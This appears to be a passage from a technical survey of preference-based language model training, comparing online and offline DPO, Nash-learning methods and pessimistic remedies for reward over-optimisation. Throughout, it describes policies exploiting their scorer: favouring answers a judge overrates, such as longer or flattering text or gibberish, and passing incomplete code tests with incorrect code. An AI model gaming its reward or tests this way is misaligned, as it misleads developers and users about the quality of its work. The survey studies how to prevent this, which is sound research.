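Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, used a large language model to judge pairs of answers during training because human labels would have cost too much. At 128 pairs per step, a run of 12,000 steps needs about 1.5 million labels, compared with 92,000 in the Pythia experiments. The judge assessed each pair in both orders, and they averaged the results to cancel the judge's bias towards one position.

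Having a judge compare the model's own answers brings back a separate scorer that the policy can exploit. If the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, online DPO has the same optimal policy as reinforcement learning with the judge as its reward model. When the policy writes an answer that the judge overrates, that answer wins its comparison, becomes more common and enters more pairs. Offline DPO has no such feedback loop. The damage can be worse if the judge's verdicts never vary. If it always picks the slightly longer of two equally good summaries, the DPO loss keeps raising the longer one's probability relative to the other's.

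Guo and colleagues showed how closely a policy follows its judge's preferences. When they prompted the judge to prefer shorter answers, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, and the answers were still better than before preference training. They present this as a convenient form of control, but the policy would learn any unintended preference of the judge in the same way.

People also compared online and offline versions of each method. The policy was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, and the judge was a much larger version.

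| Task | Loss | Online preferred | Tie | Offline preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Reddit summaries | IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| Reddit summaries | SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% |
| Helpful dialogue | DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmless dialogue | DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

The samples may have been small, since the summary results match whole numbers of comparisons out of 91, 54 and 63, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance. The judges were people, so online DPO can't have won merely by exploiting the model judge. But the comparison used the best checkpoint of each policy, so it doesn't show what happens after much longer training.

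Offline DPO's win rate dropped sharply at around step 3,500, while online DPO's kept rising. By that step offline DPO had processed about 450,000 pairs, which is nearly five passes through the data if the dataset was the same size as in the Pythia experiments. Memorisation is therefore a more plausible cause here than in those single-pass runs.

People can still label the policy's own answers if the rounds are infrequent. *onPanda* (2026) describes a tool that lets annotators correct individual tokens in a model's answer. The tool produced an average of 7.43 preference pairs per prompt, compared with 6 from ranking four answers. Pairs from successive corrections to one answer overlap heavily, so these counts probably overstate the gain in information. Using human labels in every round removes the model judge, but the annotators' biases remain.

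### Five explanations for the online advantage

Guo and colleagues trained their online policies on fresh answers labelled by a large model and their offline policies on old answers labelled by people, so both the answers and the source of the labels differed. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) made a cleaner comparison in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. A gold model with 11 billion parameters labelled four public datasets. The offline policies trained directly on these labels. The online policies trained on new answers judged by a proxy preference model, which had been trained on the same labels. The policies and the proxy had 770 million parameters each, and both kinds of training used the IPO loss.

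With both online and offline training, quality rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, on all four datasets. The online policies reached higher peak quality and were generally better at the same KL divergence. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, so better tuning doesn't explain the online advantage.

Tang and colleagues tested five explanations for the gap:

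- **Wider coverage.** They saved every pair from an online run and trained an offline policy on the pairs in random order. This policy saw exactly the same answers as the online one, but on most datasets it did little better than ordinary offline training. Data from Chatbot Arena were the likely exception.
- **Better answers.** They built a dataset from the final online policy's answers, which were very good. Offline training on it improved the starting policy only slightly.
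- **More accurate ranking.** The proxy ranked pairs more accurately than the offline policies did. But a policy's accuracy hardly predicted its win rate, and the online policies wrote better answers while ranking the original pairs at just under 50%.
- **The form of the loss.** They replaced IPO with simple imitation of the winning answer in each pair. Online training usually still did better, although offline training on the shuffled online pairs now nearly matched it. Coverage therefore matters more for imitation than for IPO.
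- **Policy size.** With policies of up to 11 billion parameters, the gap narrowed slowly but didn't close.

None of these accounted for the whole gap. The order of the data mattered most, since training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. The pairs have to resemble what the policy is generating at that point in training. Shuffling the pairs slightly did no harm, which suggests that iterative DPO can keep much of the benefit without new answers at every step. Offline training also improved when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting policy.

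These were small models from an older family, and the gold model supplied both the labels and the final verdicts, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect of label bias. In Ono and colleagues' later comparison, reinforcement learning collapsed against a weak proxy but offline DPO didn't, so training on new answers helps only as long as the scorer can rate them accurately. The proxy in Tang and colleagues' experiment also became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the proxy's training data.

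The five explanations didn't include the one Swamy and colleagues gave in 2025, that a simple reward is easier to learn than the policy it implies. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) offers a different explanation, that the losses are poorly suited to online use. It replaces the judge's choice between two answers with a numerical reward and reports better results than online versions of both RLHF and direct methods. A numerical reward carries more information than a choice, but it still comes from the same kind of fallible judge.

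### Policies that no other policy beats

A judge that compares answers in pairs doesn't have to reduce its preferences to one score per answer. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model that takes two answers and estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first. They then look for the policy with the best worst-case result:

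maximise over policies the minimum over rival policies of P(policy preferred to rival)

This is a two-player game in which each player chooses a policy. At its Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by switching, and the equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy.

The approach differs most from RLHF when preferences form a cycle. In an example adapted from Munos and colleagues, 30% of people prefer answer B to A, another 35% prefer A to C, and the remaining 35% prefer C to B. Each group chooses at random in the other two comparisons. B then beats A 65% of the time, while A beats C and C beats B 67.5% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained equally on all three comparisons ranks A slightly above the others, so RLHF without a KL penalty trains a policy that always writes A, which usually loses to B. The equilibrium policy writes A and B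 35% of the time each and C 30% of the time. It wins half of its comparisons with each of the three answers.

Self-play preference optimisation approaches such an equilibrium by making the policy compete with itself. Each round multiplies an answer's probability by

exp(step size × probability that the answer beats the current policy)

and rescales the results to add up to one. If the policy mostly writes A, then B wins and becomes more common, after which C gains on B. The latest policy can therefore keep circling, and the classic guarantee applies to the average over all rounds. Storing many past language models is impractical. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, avoids this by making the policy compete with a blend of itself and the initial policy. They prove that the latest policy then converges to the equilibrium of a version of the game with a KL penalty. The proof covers a policy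 that stores a separate probability for every answer, which no language model does.

Nash methods and direct preference methods overlap. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* proves an equivalence between IPO and Nash-MD, and Munos and colleagues describe online IPO as a form of self-play. A developer who runs IPO on fresh pairs of the model's own answers, with a preference model as the judge, is therefore already looking for a Nash equilibrium.

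The guarantee holds under the learned preference model, not under people's actual preferences. If the model's probabilities are wrong by at most 5 percentage points for every pair, the equilibrium policy wins at least 45% of real comparisons with any rival. But that limit has to hold for every answer a policy might write. If the model wrongly predicts that one piece of gibberish beats every other answer 60% of the time, then without a KL penalty the equilibrium policy writes only that gibberish and still meets the guarantee under the model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that Munos and colleagues' analysis assumes a known preference model, which leaves out the errors that cause over-optimisation.

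The KL penalty also weakens the guarantee, because a rival that moves further from the reference policy incurs a larger penalty. With a coefficient of 0.01, a rival 10 nats further from the reference than the equilibrium policy can win up to 60% of comparisons against it without breaking the equilibrium of the penalised game.

Munos and colleagues suggest that optimising preferences directly could avoid reward hacking. They also argue that a preference model depends less than a reward model on which answers were compared in the training data. This is an advantage when data are plentiful and the model is flexible, because a preference model can then learn each comparison separately. But it still has to extrapolate to unfamiliar answers, and training can push the policy towards answers that the preference model overrates.

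### Removing the reference policy

Some direct methods omit the reference policy as well as the reward model. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) defines an answer's implicit reward as beta times its average log probability per token, and requires the chosen answer to beat the rejected one by a fixed margin. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, show that its core comes from a known objective in reinforcement learning:

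average reward + alpha × entropy of the policy

The optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(reward/alpha). Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model yields SimPO's loss without its margin and division by length.

The formula has no factor for how fluent an answer is, so random text starts with the same weight as fluent text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a length-adjusted entropy coefficient of 0.1 and answers of equal length, a single good answer must score about 1.1 points above random texts to outweigh all of them together. A reference policy would make those texts extremely unlikely from the start.

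Çağatan and Akgün tested this objective online in more than 40 configurations, training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. A separate reward model scored the policy's new summaries, and GPT-4o-mini judged the results. At a learning rate of 10^−6, training with the entropy bonus over-optimised at every model size, while training with a KL penalty stayed stable. At 10^−7, the smallest model improved, but it did about as well without the entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not beat its starting point with any of six entropy coefficients, even at 5 × 10^−8.

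The explanation fits how the two terms behave. The KL penalty pulls a drifting policy back, whereas the entropy bonus grows as the policy's answers become less predictable, so it can reward the drift. Reversing the sign of the bonus prevented the collapse in the smallest model, which supports the explanation, but it did not prevent the collapse in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

The experiment is good evidence that an entropy bonus is a poor substitute for a KL penalty in this setting. It covers only one task and ran each configuration once, so luck may partly explain why the middle-sized model did worst. The online runs used reinforcement learning with a reward model, so they don't test SimPO's own loss on fresh pairs. Offline, every SimPO run with the smallest model over-optimised at a learning rate of 10^−6, whatever the margin, while a rate of 2 × 10^−7 worked well. The learning rate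 may therefore explain part of the difference between online and offline training.

### Conservative training before online training

*Pessimism's Paradox* claims that training offline with a large beta, a cautious choice because it keeps the policy close to the reference policy, makes reward hacking worse when training later continues online. The paper trained a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters using DPO at three values of beta, then continued training it online on school mathematics problems. The proxy was the average score of three small reward models, and the true objective was correct final answers.

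The measure of hacking starts with the gap

proxy reward / its starting value − true accuracy / its starting value

and adds up the gap over training, counting only the periods when it is positive. The totals were 31.1 with beta at 0.31, 43.0 at 1.00 and 145.8 at 2.38.

These numbers are weak evidence. Beta also set the strength of the penalty during online training, so the experiment can't separate the effects of cautious offline training and the later penalty. The gap was negative for most of training, which means that accuracy had grown more than the proxy, relative to their starting values. At the lowest beta, the gap reached −3 million. The formula gives about that figure if the first accuracy measurement is zero and a later one is 36%, because it then divides by a tiny constant added to prevent division by zero. The measure is too sensitive to its starting value to rank the three runs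 reliably.

Three unrelated numbers would also fall in increasing order one time in six, and the paper reports no repeat runs. It proposes that a large beta makes the policy's answers less varied. But the measured entropy was almost identical at all three betas, and the appendix proof shows entropy rising with beta, which contradicts the claim. Cautious offline training might still backfire, but a proper test would vary the offline beta while keeping the online penalty fixed.

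### Where developers still use direct methods

Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course, lists several recent open models whose developers used DPO, usually as one stage among several.

| Model | Date | Use of a direct method |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 3 (Hugging Face) | July 2025 | DPO on written-out reasoning, after supervised fine-tuning |
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | November 2025 | DPO on written-out reasoning, after supervised fine-tuning |
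| LFM2 (Liquid AI) | November 2025 | Length-normalised DPO on partly refreshed answers, before reinforcement learning |
| Nemotron 3 (NVIDIA) | December 2025 | DPO combined with a second offline loss, on data scored by a reward model |

Lambert thinks that DPO reliably produces a good model but not the best one, and that most large laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models. He presents this informed judgement as a hypothesis. He worked on Olmo 3, but leading commercial developers publish less about their training.

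The data for Olmo 3 also complicate the case for using the policy's own answers. Lambert says its developers drew on the finding that the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers matters more than which models wrote them. For example, the chosen answer might come from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. Tang and colleagues had found that a larger difference in quality alone didn't help. Lambert suggests that DPO works especially well when a model has learned from many teacher models, so the two findings may hold for different kinds of training.

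LFM2's final stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs the model's code against tests. This stage needs no preference labels, so the choice between DPO and a learned reward model doesn't arise. The policy can still exploit a weak checker, for example by writing incorrect code that passes incomplete tests. In current practice, the dispute over DPO and reward hacking therefore mainly concerns training for qualities that a program can't check, such as tone and helpfulness.

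Even there, most pipelines use a scorer. According to Lambert, most modern DPO uses labels from a strong model, so the policy can inherit that model's errors without training against it online. A fixed dataset limits the damage, though. If a scorer picks the best of eight answers to each prompt, this applies only 1.2 nats of optimisation against that scorer, whereas an online loop can add more each round.

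## Changes to the training loss that limit over-optimisation

Many changes to the DPO loss aim to limit over-optimisation. Those with the strongest theoretical support use pessimism, which means scoring an answer lower when there is little data about it.

Suppose annotators compare two answers, A and B, with the same standard answer. A wins 3 of 4 comparisons and B wins 740 of 1,000. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's estimated reward is log(3/1) = 1.10 above the standard answer's, and B's is log(740/260) = 1.05 above it. A has the higher estimate, but an answer only as good as the standard would win at least 3 of 4 comparisons 31% of the time.

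If the reference policy writes all three answers equally often and beta is 0.1, the two-stage method produces a policy that writes A 63% of the time and B 37%. DPO produces the same policy if it fits the labels exactly. With beta at 0.01, both methods produce a policy that writes A more than 99% of the time. A pessimistic method might subtract one standard error from each answer's estimated score. The standard errors are 1.15 for A and 0.07 for B, so A's score falls to −0.06 and B's to 0.97. With beta at 0.1, the policy then writes B more than 99.9% of the time.

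Barla and colleagues use a similar example to argue that DPO and RLHF both treat uncertain estimates as exact. The problem grows with the number of rare answers. Among 100 answers that are no better than the standard and have four comparisons each, about six will win all four by luck, and optimisation favours those six.

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2025) distinguishes Type I reward hacking, in which poor answers look better than they are because of chance variation in the data, from Type II, in which decent answers look worse than they are. Pessimism lowers the score of every rarely compared answer, which helps with Type I but can worsen Type II because some of those answers are good.

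### Chi-squared preference optimisation

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and Xie, 2024) argues that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimisation, and adds a penalty based on chi-squared divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of policy probability to reference probability, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts one.

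The difference matters most for rare answers. If the reference policy produces an answer once in a million samples and the trained policy produces it 1% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.08 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

Repeating DPO's derivation with a penalty of beta × (KL divergence + half the chi-squared divergence) changes one line of the loss. The margin becomes

m = beta × (ratio + log ratio) for the chosen answer − beta × (ratio + log ratio) for the rejected answer

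An answer's probability can then grow only about linearly with its reward, instead of exponentially. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million answer overrated by 1.4, the KL penalty alone, with beta at 0.1, let the optimal policy write that answer more than half the time. Adding the chi-squared penalty reduces that to about 12 times in a million. The same limit applies if the answer really is that good, so the method suits a reference policy that already writes good answers fairly often.

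The guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy one might have wanted. It depends on a coverage number C, the average over that other policy's answers of

its probability / probability in the data

A policy that spreads its output evenly over ten answers, each making up 1% of the data, has a C of 10. The trained policy falls short of that policy by at most an amount proportional to √(C/N), where N is the number of preference pairs. DPO's guarantee requires the data to cover every possible policy, so a single answer that makes up a millionth of the data raises the C in that guarantee to at least a million.

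Chi-squared preference optimisation has this guarantee only if the reference policy generated the data, because the method uses an answer's reference probability as an estimate of how much data there is on that answer. In the example with A and B, the assumption fails because the reference policy produces both equally often but B has 250 times as many comparisons. The method still gives A 55% of the time.

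The policy must also be able to represent the optimum, which a language model often cannot do. The bound contains a factor of exp(2R), where R is the range of the true reward. When R is 5, this factor is about 22,000, so the bound shows how the error scales but not how many labels a developer needs.

### Adding a supervised loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from a worst case. They look for the policy that does best against the least favourable reward function, where a reward function pays a cost for fitting the labels badly. For each policy, the objective takes the minimum over reward functions of

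weight × (policy's average reward − baseline policy's average reward − beta × KL divergence) + loss on the preference labels

In the example, lowering A's reward to that of the standard answer raises the total loss on the labels by 0.5, but doing the same to B raises it by 120. The least favourable reward function therefore gives A a low reward and leaves B's almost unchanged.

The solution is simple if the order of maximising and minimising can be swapped. For a fixed reward function, the best policy's average reward minus its KL penalty is beta × log Z. By DPO's identity, the baseline's average reward is beta × log Z plus beta times the average of log(policy / reference) over the baseline's answers. Subtracting the second from the first leaves a term that rewards the policy for making the baseline's answers likely, which is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss. With the chosen answers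 as the baseline, the full loss is

DPO loss − weight × log(policy probability of the chosen answer)

This gives a theoretical reason for a term that developers already used. In the example, B makes up 74% of the chosen answers and A makes up 0.3%, so the extra term strongly favours B. But the standard answer makes up the other 26%, so a large weight would also teach the policy to write an answer that usually loses.

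According to Barla and colleagues, the guarantee holds only for convex classes of functions and requires data that cover the baseline policy well. Neural networks generally don't satisfy the convexity condition. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that DPO with a supervised loss still over-optimised in experiments on Reddit summaries with beta at 0.01. Chi-squared preference optimisation was the only earlier remedy tested that didn't over-optimise.

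### Pessimism without knowing where the data came from

Developers often train on answers from other companies' models and can't compute the probabilities those models assigned to the answers. Barla and colleagues designed PEPO (Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization) for this case. It divides the preference pairs into separate subsets and trains a policy on each one. To save memory, the policies share one base model and differ only in a small set of added parameters.

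Each policy's loss adds a positive amount λ to the margin in the DPO loss, so the policy needs a smaller margin to fit the labels. In theory, λ is chosen as if the answer had lost two more comparisons than it did. A's record goes from 3 wins out of 4 to 3 out of 6, which gives a score of 0, and B's goes from 740 out of 1,000 to 740 out of 1,002, which gives 1.04. In practice, Barla and colleagues treat λ as an adjustable setting and report that changing it made little difference over the range they tried.

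The final policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest probability any trained policy gives it, after a correction that puts the policies' implicit rewards on the same scale. The table shows the calculation without this correction.

| Answer | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Lowest | Final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 30% | 40% | 35% | 30% | 59% |
| y2 | 20% | 59% | 63% | 20% | 39% |
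| y3 | 50% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 2% |

One policy has moved half its probability to y3, perhaps because of a quirk in its data, but the other two keep the final policy from doing the same. To sample from the final policy, one can draw an answer from any of the three policies and accept it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any of them gives that answer, divided by the probability given by the policy it was drawn from. This accepts 51% of draws here. It accepts fewer when the policies disagree more, so Barla and colleagues use a faster approximation that takes the lowest probability at each token.

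PEPO's shortfall from any other policy provably depends only on that policy's C, and the proof needs no assumption about who wrote the data. But the proof covers only a policy that stores a separate probability for every answer, and the number of labels required grows with the square of the number of possible answers. This makes the bound useless for texts of 50 tokens, since there are 10^235 of them. The theory would also require an ensemble of almost 3,800 policies, but the best results came from two or three.

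PEPO did well in tests. Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, whose answers come from several models, including GPT-4. They measured win rates against the initial model on AlpacaEval 2, using each method's best checkpoint.

| Initial model | PEPO | Chi-squared preference optimisation | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
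| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

PEPO combines several policies to generate each answer, while the other two methods use one, so part of its lead may come from combining models rather than from pessimism. DPO's win rate rose over the first few passes through the data and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. Stopping DPO at its lowest held-out loss gave a worse checkpoint than the best one, so held-out loss was a poor guide to when to stop here too, even with repeated passes through the data.

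PEPO produces no single trained network, so developers can use it only as the last stage of training. Splitting the data into too many subsets also made the 7-billion-parameter policies worse, because each policy learned from less data.

### Weighting pairs by the current policy

DPO's fixed data become less representative as the policy changes. Near the start of training, the DPO loss for one pair is approximately

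0.69 − m/2 + m²/8

The last term discourages large margins. Its gradient points in the same direction as that of a KL penalty when the policy itself generated the answers. If the reference policy generated them, this holds only while the two policies are close. Nguyen and colleagues checked this in a problem with four possible answers. As beta became smaller, the two gradients quickly diverged and eventually pointed in partly opposite directions.

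Their remedy uses importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. It multiplies each pair's loss by

(policy / reference) for the chosen answer × (policy / reference) for the rejected answer

If the reference policy generated the data and both policies can generate the same answers, the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the online DPO loss, and the gradients match again. Large weights would make training unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues cap them. The best cap in their tests was about 2.7.

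In practice, this weighting mainly slows further changes to the policy. Suppose two compared answers and an uncompared third each start at one third, and training has moved the policy to 1%, 1% and 98%. The pair's weight is then 0.0009, so training almost stops lowering the probability of the compared answers, but nothing reduces the third answer's share. Nguyen and colleagues also describe the effect as implicit early stopping, and found that the average weight fell during training.

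The importance-weighted method was tested by training Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts, using a gold reward model as both labeller and judge. With beta at 0.01, most other methods peaked in quality after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. The importance-weighted policy stopped moving at about 30 nats and kept its quality over two passes through the data, so it needed no separate evaluation to decide when to stop training.

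### Adjusting beta for each pair

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss but adjusts beta for each pair. The method estimates how policies trained with a slightly smaller or larger beta would behave by moving the current policy's token scores away from or towards the reference policy's, respectively. It lowers beta for a pair if the smaller beta separates the chosen answer from the rejected one more clearly than the current beta does, and the larger beta separates them less clearly. It raises beta if the order is reversed. The average of the adjusted values becomes the starting beta for the next batch.

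An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with the method had a length-controlled win rate of 46.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.3% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, its win rate was 36.7%, compared with 32.6% for DPO. The DPO figures come from an earlier paper, so the comparison may also reflect differences between training runs. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the method's best win rate was higher than DPO's. The method also performed better at a given KL divergence than two methods that periodically update the reference policy.

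The method is not guaranteed to prevent over-optimisation. It uses the policy's own ranking of the recorded pair to set how far the policy moves, and that ranking gives no information about answers outside the data. The results are stronger evidence that using a single beta is inefficient than that adjusting beta prevents a decline.

### Training the policy to match a reward model

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, bring the reward model back into direct training. They first train an ordinary reward model on the preference pairs. They then train the policy so that its implicit rewards differ by the same amount as the reward model's scores:

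loss = (score of answer 1 − score of answer 2 − m)²

Here m is the usual DPO margin between the two answers. The reward model's scores are finite, so the target margin is finite even for a pair with only one label. This stage requires no further labels, and the policy generates no answers during training. Developers can score all the pairs in advance and can use a reward model larger than the policy.

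Fisch and colleagues prove that this loss produces the same policy as the two-stage method if the pairs cover every possible answer. The theorem assumes that the true reward is known, but the equivalence also holds for a flawed reward model. With full coverage, the policy would therefore reproduce all of that model's errors, including those on bizarre answers. With a limited dataset, training can't search for such errors, but the loss again doesn't determine the probabilities of answers that were never compared.

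To allow for errors in the reward model, the pessimistic version uses a family of reward models and seeks a policy that improves on the reference policy even under the least favourable of them. In practice, this adds a KL penalty averaged over the reference policy's answers, which is equivalent to a supervised loss on those answers. The family needs to be large enough to contain a good reward model, but if it is too large, any change to the policy will score worse under some member, so training will barely change the policy.

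Fisch and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries relabelled by a gold reward model. They selected training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. They trained the family of five reward models on subsets in which longer summaries won at different rates.

All the versions that learned from reward models beat DPO and IPO when longer summaries won half the time or less. Learning from a family of reward models worked best in this range, often because the policy matched a reward model whose length bias was opposite to that of the training data. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, learning from a single reward model worked best.

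The experiment shows that this kind of pessimism can help with biased labels, but the researchers knew which bias to vary. A family of checkpoints from one reward model gave no improvement.

### Ensembles and supported tokens in reinforcement learning

Developers can also apply pessimism in the two-stage method by training several reward models and using the lowest score for each answer, or by subtracting a penalty that grows with the models' disagreement. If four reward models each overrate a bad answer 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all four overrate it only once in 10,000 cases. The ensemble offers no protection against errors that all the models share. Dai and colleagues tested both approaches with four reward models and found that over-optimisation usually continued, which they attribute to shared errors on unfamiliar answers.

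Behaviour-supported policy optimisation is designed to keep the policy away from answers unlike those in the preference data. The reward model has a second output that predicts the next token in that data. During reinforcement learning, the method separately estimates how much reward an unfinished answer is likely to earn. When the policy generates a token that is implausible given the preference data, the method sets this estimate to its lowest possible value. It leaves the estimates for plausible tokens unchanged, whereas a KL penalty also discourages the policy from changing how often it gives familiar answers.

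Dai and colleagues prove that the policy improves steadily until it reaches the best policy that uses only supported tokens. In the theorem, a token counts as unsupported only if its probability is exactly zero, so a practical version needs a cutoff. In tests with three sizes of proxy reward model, the gold reward kept rising throughout training, even at KL divergences where it had started to fall for policies trained with a KL penalty.

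An answer made of plausible tokens can still be false or flattering, and the method assumes that the reward model scores such answers accurately. Dai and colleagues also point out that the reward model may be unreliable on every answer to an unfamiliar prompt.

### Quality lost under ordinary settings

A remedy that restrains training can lower quality when training would have gone well without it. Nguyen and colleagues compared several methods under the same settings, with one pass through the data and beta at 0.05. The dialogue columns show win rates against the chosen answers in the dataset.

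| Method | Dialogue, reward model as judge | Dialogue, GPT-4 as judge | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| DPO with supervised loss | 81.5% | 66.5% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
| DPO with length correction | 83.9% | 58.0% | 3.7% | 5.24 |
| Chi-squared preference optimisation | 81.3% | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| Importance-weighted DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

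With GPT-4 as the judge, three of the four remedies did worse than plain DPO on dialogue, by 4 to 13 percentage points. The advantage of chi-squared preference optimisation on AlpacaEval 2 is equivalent to only about eight wins on the benchmark's 805 prompts. Nguyen and colleagues don't show whether DPO over-optimised at these settings, so the remedies' lower scores may not come entirely from guarding against a problem that wasn't there. But they show that a method that prevents a decline at a very small beta doesn't necessarily give better answers at an ordinary one.

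Fisch and colleagues found a smaller effect on dialogue data without added bias. Distillation from a single reward model and plain DPO each won 48.2% of comparisons against the other, so adding the reward model brought no measurable benefit. Distillation from a family of reward models beat DPO by 49.7% to 46.9%.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

The remedies also differ in the cause of failure they address.

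| Failure | Remedies | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little data about rare answers | Chi-squared penalty, supervised loss, PEPO, reward-model ensembles | Good rare answers also lose probability, and ensemble members can share errors |
| The policy moves away from the data | Importance weighting, behaviour-supported optimisation | The policy may miss good answers unlike those in the data |
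| One label makes a preference look certain | IPO, reward-model distillation | Uncompared answers can still gain probability |
| Chosen answers become less likely | DPO-Positive, supervised loss | The policy may imitate mediocre chosen answers |
| The policy can't represent the true reward | AuxDPO | The theory holds only near the reference policy |
| Proxy errors reverse the direction of an update | SignCert-PO | Confident errors by the reward model |
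| Labels favour an unwanted trait | Length correction, a family of reward models with different biases | Biases that nobody has identified |

Pessimism is weakest against consistently wrong labels, because it measures only the amount of data. Random errors are easier to handle. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the logarithmic loss in chi-squared preference optimisation with a squared one to make it more robust to corrupted labels. No such change can correct a mistake that most annotators share. Suppose B won 740 of its 1,000 comparisons because it flattered the user. The pessimistic correction lowers its score by only 0.07, and the policy still writes it more than 99.9% of the time.
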